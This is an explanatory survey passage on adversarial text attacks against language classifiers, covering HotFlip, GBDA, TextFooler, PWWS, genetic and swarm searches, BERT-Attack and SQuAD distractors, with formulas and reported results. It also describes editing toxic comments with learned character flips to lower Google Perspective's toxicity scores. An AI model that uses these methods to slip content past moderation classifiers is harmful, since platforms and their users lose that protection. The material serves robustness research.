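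A chain of flips can have a larger total than a single flip merely because it has more terms. To compensate, the program divides the total by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the combined move through the input space, where $N$ is the number of flips. If the three flips for "chat" add up to 1.5, the adjusted score is 1.5/√6, or about 0.61. A single flip with a gain of 0.9 scores 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, so it ranks higher.

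One edit is often not enough, and the most damaging single edit may not be part of the most damaging pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number (the beam width) of promising altered texts and extends each by one edit at every step. It computes new gradients for each altered text because earlier edits change the effect of later ones. It scores a sequence of edits by adding up the gains estimated at each step.

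A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has about 200 × 70 = 14,000 possible flips. To make five flips with a beam width of 10, an exact search would try every possible flip on 10 texts at each step, which takes about 14,000 × 10 × 5 = 700,000 forward passes. HotFlip needs about 10 × 5 = 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes.

In Gil and colleagues' experiments, a wider beam helped HotFlip mainly on comments that consisted mostly of repeated profanities, about 15% of the total. Across all the toxic comments, HotFlip needed an average of 13.8 flips to change the prediction when it kept only the best text at each step, and 4.6 with a beam width of 5. On the other 85% of comments, the averages were 2.24 and 2.18.

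### News stories and human readers

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a dataset of news stories on four topics. Their model used filters to build a representation of each word from its characters, and an LSTM then processed the words in order. The attack used beam search with a width of 10 and could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It could not turn one word into another word in the vocabulary, which ruled out changes such as "winner" to "whiner".

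For more than 90% of the stories, HotFlip found a version that the model misclassified with at least 90% confidence. This is a stricter test than most, since an attack usually counts as successful as soon as the label changes. With the confidence threshold lowered to 50%, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of its edits were flips, and it used deletions twice as often as insertions.

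In a story of 200 characters, 4.18% is about eight characters. The examples at the start of the paper change only one. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the township of Soweto makes the model switch its label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence in the new label. But the model had only 57% confidence in its original label, so this story was easier to attack than most.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people could still recognise a story's topic after HotFlip had edited it. They took 600 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly and used HotFlip to alter half of them so that the classifier got them wrong. At least three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each story. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

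This is good evidence of validity but provides little evidence about naturalness, because the workers only had to choose a topic, which they could do even if the spelling looked odd.

### Why so few word swaps worked

The same calculation applies to words if the one-hot vector has a slot for every word in the vocabulary. Without constraints, the most damaging replacement for "good" in a favourable review may well be "bad", which changes the review's correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded common function words and swaps between forms of the same word.

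Under these rules, HotFlip fooled a CNN trained on SST with one or two word swaps on only 41 sentences, 2% of the test sentences the model had classified correctly. Some of these swaps replaced a mildly positive word in a negative review with a strongly positive one. For example, one reviewer called "Enigma" a good name for a deliberately obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the predicted label.

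Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the two models represent words. A word-level model can only look up words in its table, but a character-level model computes a representation for any string, and that representation may be close to those of unrelated words. After one flip changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in their news model were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five. The nearest words to "taln", a misspelling of "talk", included "tall" and "tale".

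The constraints matter at least as much. The character attack could use almost any symbol in any position, while the word attack had only a few close synonyms for each word. The estimated gain from a swap depends on the difference between the two words' embeddings, which is usually small for similar words, so the similarity rule removes most of the swaps with the highest estimated gains. The 2% figure is therefore evidence that one model resisted one or two very conservative swaps, not that word-level models are robust.

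### Imitating HotFlip without gradients

HotFlip needs the target's parameters and runs a new search for every text. Gil and colleagues avoided both by training a second network to predict which flip HotFlip would make. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed another learned attack.

Gil and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each less than a 15% probability of being toxic. Each flip became a training example containing the text before the flip, the position of the flip and the new character. They trained an LSTM on about 46,000 to 64,000 of these examples, depending on the version, to predict the position and the new character. To attack a new comment, the program applies the predicted flip, feeds the result back into the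 LSTM and repeats.

The best version, DistFlip+, changed the classifier's prediction after an average of 5.05 flips, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam width of 10 and 56 for random flips. It was 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam width of 10 and 19 times faster than HotFlip with a beam width of 5. Some of this speed comes from work done in advance, since HotFlip had to generate the training data.

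The imitator can also attack a model whose parameters are secret. Gil and colleagues edited 136 toxic comments with DistFlip+ until their own classifier no longer rated them toxic, then submitted the results to Google's Perspective. An average of five flips per comment lowered the average toxicity score from 0.90 to 0.67. The label changed for 42% of the comments, but many of these changes may have been small drops across the 0.7 boundary, because moving from "toxic" (above 0.7) to "uncertain" (0.3 to 0.7) counted as a change.

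People still recognised the insults. Annotators rated 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments as toxic, and 87.6% of those altered by DistFlip-5, a slightly weaker version. Attacks transfer less reliably in other settings. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that passages made with HotFlip performed poorly against search models whose gradients the attacker had not used.

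### Optimising probabilities instead of words

HotFlip makes one replacement at a time. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) proposed the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which instead adjusts the probability of every token at every position and picks words only at the end.

For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the attack keeps a table $\Theta$ of $n \times V$ numbers. Applying softmax to row $i$ gives a list of probabilities $\pi_i$ for position $i$. The model then receives a weighted average of the token embeddings:

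$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j)$$

If "good" has probability 0.9 and "decent" has 0.1, the model receives 0.9 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.1 times the embedding of "decent". The loss changes smoothly with these probabilities, so the attack can adjust them in many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

The danger is that a blend may fool the model when no real word would. GBDA therefore trains on random samples that are close to single tokens, using a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

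$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

Each $g$ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. Suppose the table has 2.0 for "good" and 1.0 for "decent", and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5. At $T = 1$ the sample is 40% "good" and 60% "decent", but at $T = 0.1$ it is 2% and 98%, so it is almost a single word. Over many draws, "decent" has the higher total 27% of the time, which is the probability that softmax gives it from the table values.

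The full objective adds two penalties to the attack's own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(e(\tilde{\pi}), y; h)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \text{NLL}_g(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \rho_g(x, \tilde{\pi})$$

The first term falls to zero once the target model $h$ scores some wrong label above the correct label $y$ by a set margin. The second is high when a language model $g$ assigns the text a low probability, which discourages ungrammatical wording. The third is high when the tokens of the original text $x$ have no close match in the altered text, as measured by contextual embeddings. The two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties. HotFlip's word-level rules exclude any swap that breaks them, but GBDA can accept a less similar word if it damages the prediction enough.

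The table starts with a high value for each original token and zero for everything else. After adjusting it 100 times, the program samples up to 100 texts from it and stops at the first one the model gets wrong. This takes about 20 seconds per example.

Drawing texts from a finished table requires no gradients, so an attacker can build the table using one model and try the texts on another that returns only labels. Guo and colleagues did this by building the table with GPT-2 and attacking BERT. They compared the results with BERT-Attack, a black-box attack that uses a BERT model to generate replacement words and needs the target's scores. The results table gives BERT's accuracy, with the average similarity between original and altered texts in brackets.

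| Dataset | No attack | GBDA using BERT's gradients | GBDA using GPT-2's gradients | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.5% (0.80) | 8.8% (0.69) | 10.6% (0.63) |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.4% (0.94) | 2.6% (0.83) | 5.1% (0.77) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 1.8% (0.96) | 8.5% (0.92) | 11.4% (0.86) |

On Yelp, the attack without access to BERT's gradients did more damage than the attack with access, probably because it could draw up to 1,000 texts instead of 100 and its texts differed more from the originals.

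An independent comparison in *TextGrad* (2022), which introduces a rival gradient attack, is less favourable. Against BERT on single sentences from SST, BERT-Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded 86.44% of the time, compared with 85.70% for GBDA and 56.07% for HotFlip, which both do. On an entailment dataset, GBDA did better than BERT-Attack, at 93.37% against 88.77%.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the changes. Workers saw an altered Yelp review beside an unaltered text and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. They were right 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, another attack, which uses a language model to suggest words. Guessing would give 50%.

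That experiment measured naturalness but not validity, and some of the published examples may be invalid. In one entailment pair, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" for a pesticide limit to "There is varying assigned value". In another, it replaced "not" with "also" in a sentence about fair representation. Both edits remove the negation that made the two sentences contradict each other, so the model may have been right to change its answer.

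GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. Its table needs 1.5 million numbers for a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, although the final edit may change only a few words. The language model that checks fluency must split text into the same tokens as the target, so Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT. Adapting the attack to a new task can take far longer than the 20 seconds it spends on each example. *SPARTA* (2025), which used GBDA as a baseline against models that find objects in images from written descriptions, reports that choosing GBDA's settings took about 31 hours on 24 graphics processors.

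## Replacing words with synonyms

HotFlip's word swaps fooled a sentiment model on only 2% of sentences, because its rules allowed hardly any replacements for most words. Later attacks chose from longer lists of candidates and changed more words in each text. One of them, TextFooler, cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% using only the model's output scores.

Longer synonym lists make it impractical to try every combination. If a review has ten replaceable words with four synonyms each, every position has five options, counting the original word, so the review has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, versions. An attacker therefore has to decide where to get candidates, which words to change first and how to search the combinations.

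### Where the candidate words come from

The obvious source of synonyms is a thesaurus such as WordNet, a large database of English that groups words that share a meaning. Its lists are short, and it has no synonyms for many words, including most proper nouns.

Word embeddings are more flexible. An attacker can take the words whose embeddings are closest to the original word's, and can get a longer list by accepting more distant words, though these are usually worse substitutes.

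Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used a third source, HowNet, which labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Zang and colleagues compared the three sources on film-review sentences, one of which mentions a pie dish:

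| Source | Candidates for "pie" | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, filtered by a language model | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake | 3.27 |
| WordNet | none | 3.08 |
| HowNet sememes | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, break, cake, pizza, chocolate and 55 more | 10.97 |

Sememes supply more candidates partly because they are coarse. "Pie" and "cheese" are both food, but they are not synonyms. Swapping them rarely affects whether a film review is favourable, but in an entailment task it can change the correct answer.

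A fourth source of replacement words is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. The words it predicts fit the sentence, but a word with the opposite meaning often fits just as well.

### Why opposites have similar embeddings

Ordinary embeddings can also place opposites close together, because they group words that occur in similar contexts, and people write about "expensive" and "inexpensive" restaurants in nearly identical sentences. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with "cheaper" or "inexpensive" would reverse the meaning.

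Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing embeddings using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It defines the distance $d$ between two words as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The distance is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The program then moves the embeddings to reduce the sum of three penalties:

$$\text{antonyms:} \quad \sum_{(u,w) \in A} \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)\big)$$

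$$\text{synonyms:} \quad \sum_{(u,w) \in S} d(v'_u, v'_w)$$

$$\text{old neighbours:} \quad \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\big(0,\; d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

Here $v$ is an embedding before the adjustment and $v'$ is the same embedding after it. $A$ and $S$ are the lists of antonym and synonym pairs, and $N(i)$ is the set of words originally within a distance of 0.2 of word $i$. If "expensive" is 0.3 from "inexpensive" and 0.4 from "costly", the antonym pair adds a penalty of 0.7, which disappears once the two embeddings are at right angles. The synonym pair adds 0.4, which shrinks as the words move together. The third penalty discourages words from moving away from their original neighbours, which preserves the information the embeddings captured from ordinary text.

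Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted GloVe's word vectors using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, which took less than two minutes on a laptop. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation between GloVe's ranking and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

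Even after counter-fitting, a word's neighbours are not always synonyms. Those of "British" include "London" and "BBC". Each word also has a single embedding for all its senses. This may be why "shoemaker" became a candidate to replace "pie", since "cobbler" can mean a dessert or a person who mends shoes. A follow-up paper, *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), criticises counter-fitting for moving synonyms together and antonyms apart without accounting for how this affects their relation to other words.

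### TextFooler

TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. It first ranks the words of the text by deleting each in turn and running the model on what remains. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the model's score for the correct label $Y$ on text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus i}$ be the text without word $i$. If the model still predicts $Y$, the importance of the word is the drop in that score:

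$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label $\bar{Y}$, the rise in that label's score counts too:

$$I_i = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

The program drops common function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking and starts with the most important word left. It collects up to 50 of that word's nearest neighbors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and discards any that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the new sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one embedding. It rejects candidates that bring the similarity below a set threshold.

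If any surviving candidate changes the model's prediction, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it substitutes the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, or leaves the word unchanged if none lowers it, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the prediction.

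In an example of the procedure with invented scores, the model rates the review "A charming film with a superb cast" positive with probability 0.96.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| superb | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| cast | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Deleting "charming" flips the label, so its importance is (0.96 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.04) = 1.12. Among its neighbours, the program discards "charm" because it is a noun and "glamorous" because it takes the sentence similarity below the threshold. The probability of the original label is 0.93 with "delightful", 0.90 with "lovely" and 0.71 with "cute". None of these flips the label, so the program keeps "cute", which lowers the probability most.

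It then tries replacements for "superb". With "excellent" the probability is 0.62, with "magnificent" 0.47 and with "wondrous" 0.41. The last two flip the label. "Wondrous" lowers the probability further, but "magnificent" keeps the sentence closer to the original, so the program outputs "A cute film with a magnificent cast". The attack has queried the model 14 times: once for the original, seven times for the deletions (including function words) and six times for the candidates.

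The paper describes a similarity check that compares each candidate with the original text, but the published pseudocode compares it with the text as altered so far. Under the pseudocode, several small changes in meaning could each pass the check and still add up to a large one.

### How much damage TextFooler did

These are the results against BERT, with 1,000 test examples per dataset. In the "random order" column, the attack changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by importance.

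| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without attack | With TextFooler | With random order | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% | 357 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | not tested | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% | 60 |

On MR, this means changing about three words in a 20-word review. On SNLI, the lengths refer to the second sentence of each pair, the one being attacked, so the attack usually changed one or two words. On all three datasets with a random-order test, most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing which words to replace. Three words picked at random from a review often have little effect on the classifier's prediction.

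Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered BERT's accuracy on MR further, from 11.5% to 6.2%, and took fewer queries, but it also allowed worse substitutes. For example, "melrose place" became "melrose mise" without the filter and "melrose spot" with it. "Melrose spot" is closer to the original meaning but still spoils the name of a television series. Later researchers disputed how well such filters preserve meaning.

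The paper lists several kinds of error. A replacement can match the wrong sense of a word, as when "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money", or break the grammar, as when "biking" became "motorcycle". It can also change the correct label on one task but not on another. If a premise mentions a kid in a red hat, "a kid is running" may follow from it, but "a girl is running" does not. The same replacement would not change a sentiment label. In the paper's own test with human judges, labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.

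TextFooler's examples did not transfer well between models on long reviews. BERT and the LSTM both scored around 90% on ordinary IMDB reviews. BERT still scored 87.9% on examples that had fooled the LSTM, and the LSTM scored 85.1% on those that had fooled BERT. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where examples made for BERT reduced the accuracy of ESIM, another entailment model, to 54.6%. DeepWordBug's misspellings had transferred much better between LSTMs. Unlike a misspelling, a synonym is usually in every model's vocabulary, and each model may have learned something different about it.

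*Is BERT Really Robust?* also concludes that adversarial examples made for more accurate models, such as BERT, transfer better. Its results support this in only one of the four cases where examples made for BERT and for another model were tested on the same target model. For example, IMDB examples made for the LSTM cut the CNN's accuracy to 74.9%, while those made for BERT cut it only to 84.1%.

### Important words with no good replacement

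Deletion shows how much a classifier relies on a word, but not whether any permitted synonym would fool it. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take both into account when choosing the order. Their attack, PWWS, first measures each word's saliency $S_i$, which is how far the correct label's probability falls when the unknown token replaces the word. It then tries all the word's WordNet synonyms and records the largest fall any of them causes, $\Delta P_i^*$. The word's priority is

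$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \times \Delta P_i^*$$

Suppose "charming" has a saliency of 0.56 and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.25, while "superb" has a saliency of 0.26 and its best synonym lowers it by 0.30. Softmax gives "charming" e^0.56 / e^0.26, or about 1.35 times, the weight of "superb", which is enough to rank "charming" first. If the best synonym for "superb" lowered the probability by 0.40, "superb" would rank first. Because softmax turns even large differences in saliency into modest differences in weight, the order depends mainly on how much the synonyms lower the probability.

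The program then makes the chosen replacements in that order until the label changes. It chooses each synonym by testing it in the original text and does not revise the choice after other words change, so it can miss replacements that only work together.

On IMDB, PWWS cut a CNN's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words. A version that chose synonyms the same way and worked through each review from left to right cut accuracy to 10.00% but replaced 15.06% of the words. A good order mainly lets an attack succeed with fewer changes. The order made much less difference to accuracy here than in TextFooler's test, where the random version had to stop at a fixed share of words. The left-to-right version could continue until the label changed.

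The attack was weaker on topic classification than on sentiment classification. It reduced another CNN's accuracy on AG News from 90.56% to 56.72%.

WordNet synonyms can have different connotations. In one published example, replacing "funny" with "laughable" in "this movie was funny as hell" changed the LSTM's label from positive to negative. "Laughable" often expresses contempt, so the new label was partly justified, although the rest of the review was clearly favourable.

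PWWS also replaces names, for which WordNet has few synonyms. It chooses the name of the same type, such as another place, that appears most often in texts with other labels. Ren and colleagues regard this as a slight change in meaning, but it can make a news story false. The new name is also associated with a different topic, so it may be legitimate evidence for that topic.

### Searching combinations with a genetic algorithm

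TextFooler and PWWS use greedy search. They replace one word at a time and never undo a replacement, even if a different choice would have combined better with later replacements. A genetic algorithm instead works on many altered texts at once and combines parts of the better ones.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known attack of this kind. Its basic operation replaces one word. The program picks a word at random, favouring words with more close neighbours, and takes up to eight of its neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings. A language model ranks these by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the program keeps the best four. It tries each one on the target model and inserts the one that gives the desired wrong label the highest probability.

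The full search works as follows:

1. Apply the basic operation to the original text 60 times to produce 60 altered texts, each with one replacement.
2. Run the target model on each text. Its fitness is the probability of the desired wrong label.
3. If the model gives the fittest text that label, stop.
4. Otherwise, carry the fittest text over to the next generation and create 59 new ones. To create each, draw two parents, with fitter texts more likely to be drawn, and take the word at each position from either parent with equal probability.
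5. Apply the basic operation to each new text and return to step 2. Give up after 20 generations.

For example, one parent might be "A delightful film with a superb cast" and the other "A charming film with a magnificent cast". A child could inherit both replacements, giving "A delightful film with a magnificent cast", or neither. The attack also counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% in an entailment sentence.

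Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on texts that the models had classified correctly. It fooled an LSTM on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one case, the model relabelled the "terrible acting" review as positive. On SNLI, the attack succeeded on 70% of 500 sentence pairs and changed 23% of the words in the second sentence. These sentences averaged nine words, so the limit allowed only two changes. In one example, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the model's label from entailment to contradiction.

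Repeating the basic operation without a population succeeded on only 52% of the reviews. This method is a weak version of greedy search because it picks words at random. TextFooler's greedy search succeeded 99.7% of the time against similar LSTMs on IMDB, though it had more candidate words and no limit on the number of changes.

Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original labels. The volunteers rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which is near the middle of the scale, though the researchers call the difference small.

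The genetic attack's search is slow and needs many queries. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared it with TextFooler against BERT on IMDB. The genetic attack averaged 6,493 queries and about 43 minutes per review, while TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries and 42 seconds. The genetic attack still left BERT with 45.7% accuracy, although that figure comes from only 50 reviews.

This does not show that genetic search is worse than greedy search, since the genetic search's language model leaves it with fewer words to choose from. In tests for *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), the language model removed about 65% of the candidates on average. A fair comparison of the two search methods must give them the same candidates.

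### Particle swarms and a fairer test of search

Zang and colleagues ran such a test as part of their work on sememes. They also added another search method, particle swarm optimisation, which was inspired by flocks of birds.

Their program keeps 60 altered texts and stores the best version of each so far, as well as the best version overall. In every round, a text may copy words from its own best version and then from the overall best. The program favours a text's own best version in early rounds, which spreads the search out, and the overall best in later rounds, which makes the texts converge. It also replaces words at random, but less often as more of a text's words are changed. A text with a quarter of its words changed receives another random replacement half the time, and a text with half its words changed receives none.

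The figures are success rates against BERT on up to 1,000 correctly classified texts per dataset. The first row is PWWS.

| Candidates | Search | IMDB | SST | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| Sememes | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| Sememes | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

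With the same WordNet candidates, both population-based searches beat greedy search. The benefit was largest on IMDB, where replacing greedy search with a particle swarm added 23.2 percentage points, while switching from WordNet to sememes under greedy search added only 7.5. On SNLI, changing the search added 9.9 points and switching to sememes added 13.6. A long review offers many combinations even if each word has few synonyms, but an eight-word sentence does not. Zang and colleagues also tested sememes with genetic search, but all six published figures for that combination match those for another, probably because of a copying error.

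Human judges gave the original sentiment label to 72.0% of the sememe attack's successful examples against BERT, compared with 90.0% of unaltered sentences. The attack succeeded more often than PWWS and the genetic attack, with no significant difference in how often judges chose the original label.

Looser embedding constraints reduced validity. When Zang and colleagues relaxed them for the genetic attack against BERT on SST, the attack's success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful examples that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives valid examples for about 49% of the sentences before the change and 47% after it, so the higher success rate did not yield more valid examples. Against an LSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from about 44% to 54%, so looser constraints sometimes find more valid examples.

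### Asking a language model for replacements

An embedding gives "bank" the same neighbours in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, instead uses BERT to suggest words that suit the sentence. It scores each word's importance much as TextFooler does, but replaces the word with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it.

To find replacements, the program gives BERT the complete sentence, including the word to be replaced. Li and colleagues illustrate the reason with the sentence "I like the cat". If the program hid "cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog", but leaving the word visible tends to keep the suggestions closer to the original meaning. One pass through BERT produces candidates for every position, so the program does not have to run a language model on each attempt. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the program combines candidates for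 the pieces and ranks the combinations by the probability BERT assigns them.

On AG News, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, while changing 15.4% of the words instead of 22.0% and using 213 queries instead of 357. It was less effective on SNLI's second sentences, leaving accuracy at 7.4% compared with 4.0% for TextFooler, but it used 16 queries instead of 60. Li and colleagues warn that replacements based on context are less reasonable in very short sentences.

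BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the program filters out known antonyms in sentiment tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes remain. In one favourable review, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", which is fluent but implies that the recommendation is excessive. Human judges correctly classified 91% of original IMDB reviews and 85% of altered ones. On MNLI, an entailment dataset with more varied writing than SNLI, their accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%. Many of the attack's successes on MNLI may therefore be texts whose correct answer had changed or become unclear.

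*BAE* (2020) hides a word and uses BERT to predict a replacement from the surrounding text alone. The attack can also insert a new word to the left or right of an existing one, or replace a word and then insert another beside it. Like TextFooler, it tries words in order of importance. If several candidates flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. It stops when the label changes or it has tried every word.

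Hiding the original word makes a fluent replacement with a different meaning more likely. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, give several examples from their own runs of BAE. In one review, it changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking to "a short, naturally dramatic piece", which reads naturally but loses the praise in "powerful". In another, it changed "tears" to "greed".

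CLARE, another attack from 2020, uses RoBERTa in the same fill-in-the-blank way. According to Singh and colleagues, CLARE can replace, insert or merge words. Merging might turn "really funny" into "hilarious", which a word-for-word attack cannot do. These extra kinds of edit also create more ways to change what a text claims. For example, inserting "barely" before "funny" keeps the sentence grammatical and all its original words in place, but turns praise into criticism.

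### Synonym attacks published in 2026

Singh and colleagues returned to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. It also uses counter-fitted embeddings, but it chooses each replacement based on the four words on either side of the original word instead of the original word itself. It has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity constraint.

GAversary reportedly lowers accuracy more than BAE and A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by gradient. The targets were a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, so the results are weak evidence about the large language models of 2026.

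| Target and dataset | No attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MR | 76.83% | 27.58% | 44.28% | 5.82% |
| BERT, MR | 84.24% | 36.49% | 59.76% | 19.51% |
| BERT, AG News | 95.14% | 81.55% | 82.86% | 73.17% |

When attacking BERT on MR reviews, GAversary changed 20.74% of the words, compared with 13.73% for BAE, and used about twice as many queries, so its looser constraints may explain much of its advantage over BAE. In 2019, TextFooler had already reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5% while changing fewer words than GAversary, although the two papers used different trained copies of BERT.

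Singh and colleagues did not ask people to check the examples. They report an average sentence similarity of 0.84 for GAversary's MR examples against BERT, close to BAE's 0.85, but they also found bad replacements, such as other Australian cities for "Melbourne" and "per" for "the", a word the attack was supposed to leave unchanged. The paper also gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

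Two other attacks also replace words with synonyms but assume the attacker has less access to the model. *LBA* (2026) uses only the predicted label and must stay within a fixed number of queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) chooses its edits using a group of substitute models, then submits several altered versions of each text to the real target. It counts the attack as successful if any version works, so its success rate is not directly comparable with that of a transfer test that allows one attempt per text.

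## Adding distractor sentences and paraphrasing

Replacing letters or words leaves a text's structure unchanged, but some attacks add a whole sentence or rewrite an existing one. In the best-known attack that adds a sentence, Jia and Liang inserted a distractor into each SQuAD paragraph. A distractor is a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is about something else. The correct answer stays the same unless the distractor contradicts it.

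Jia and Liang put the distractor at the end of the paragraph because a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

### Writing a distractor

Their main attack, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples starts with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with nearby words in GloVe. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", giving "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
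2. Invent an answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. The type in this example, a proper noun that the software could not classify further, has the fake answer "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using one of about 50 handwritten rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
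4. Have people repair and filter the sentence. Five crowdworkers each correct it independently, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

This leaves up to five sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent adds a random approved sentence, so it doesn't need to query the model. If the first step changes nothing or the crowdworkers reject every version, the paragraph stays unchanged and still counts towards the score.

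AddAny adds a string of ten words that need not be grammatical. It starts with random common words and replaces them one position at a time. The candidates for each position are 20 random common words and every word in the question. AddAny runs the model with each candidate and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. It stops when the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one. If three passes over the ten positions fail, it generates four more random strings and searches all five for up to three more passes. This can take thousands of model queries per question. AddCommon works the same way but draws its candidates only from common words.

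### Models and people on the same questions

SQuAD scores an answer by F1, which measures how many words it shares with the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "Broncos", all of the model's words are right (precision 100%) but it found only half of the correct ones (recall 50%). F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1.5} \approx 67\%$$

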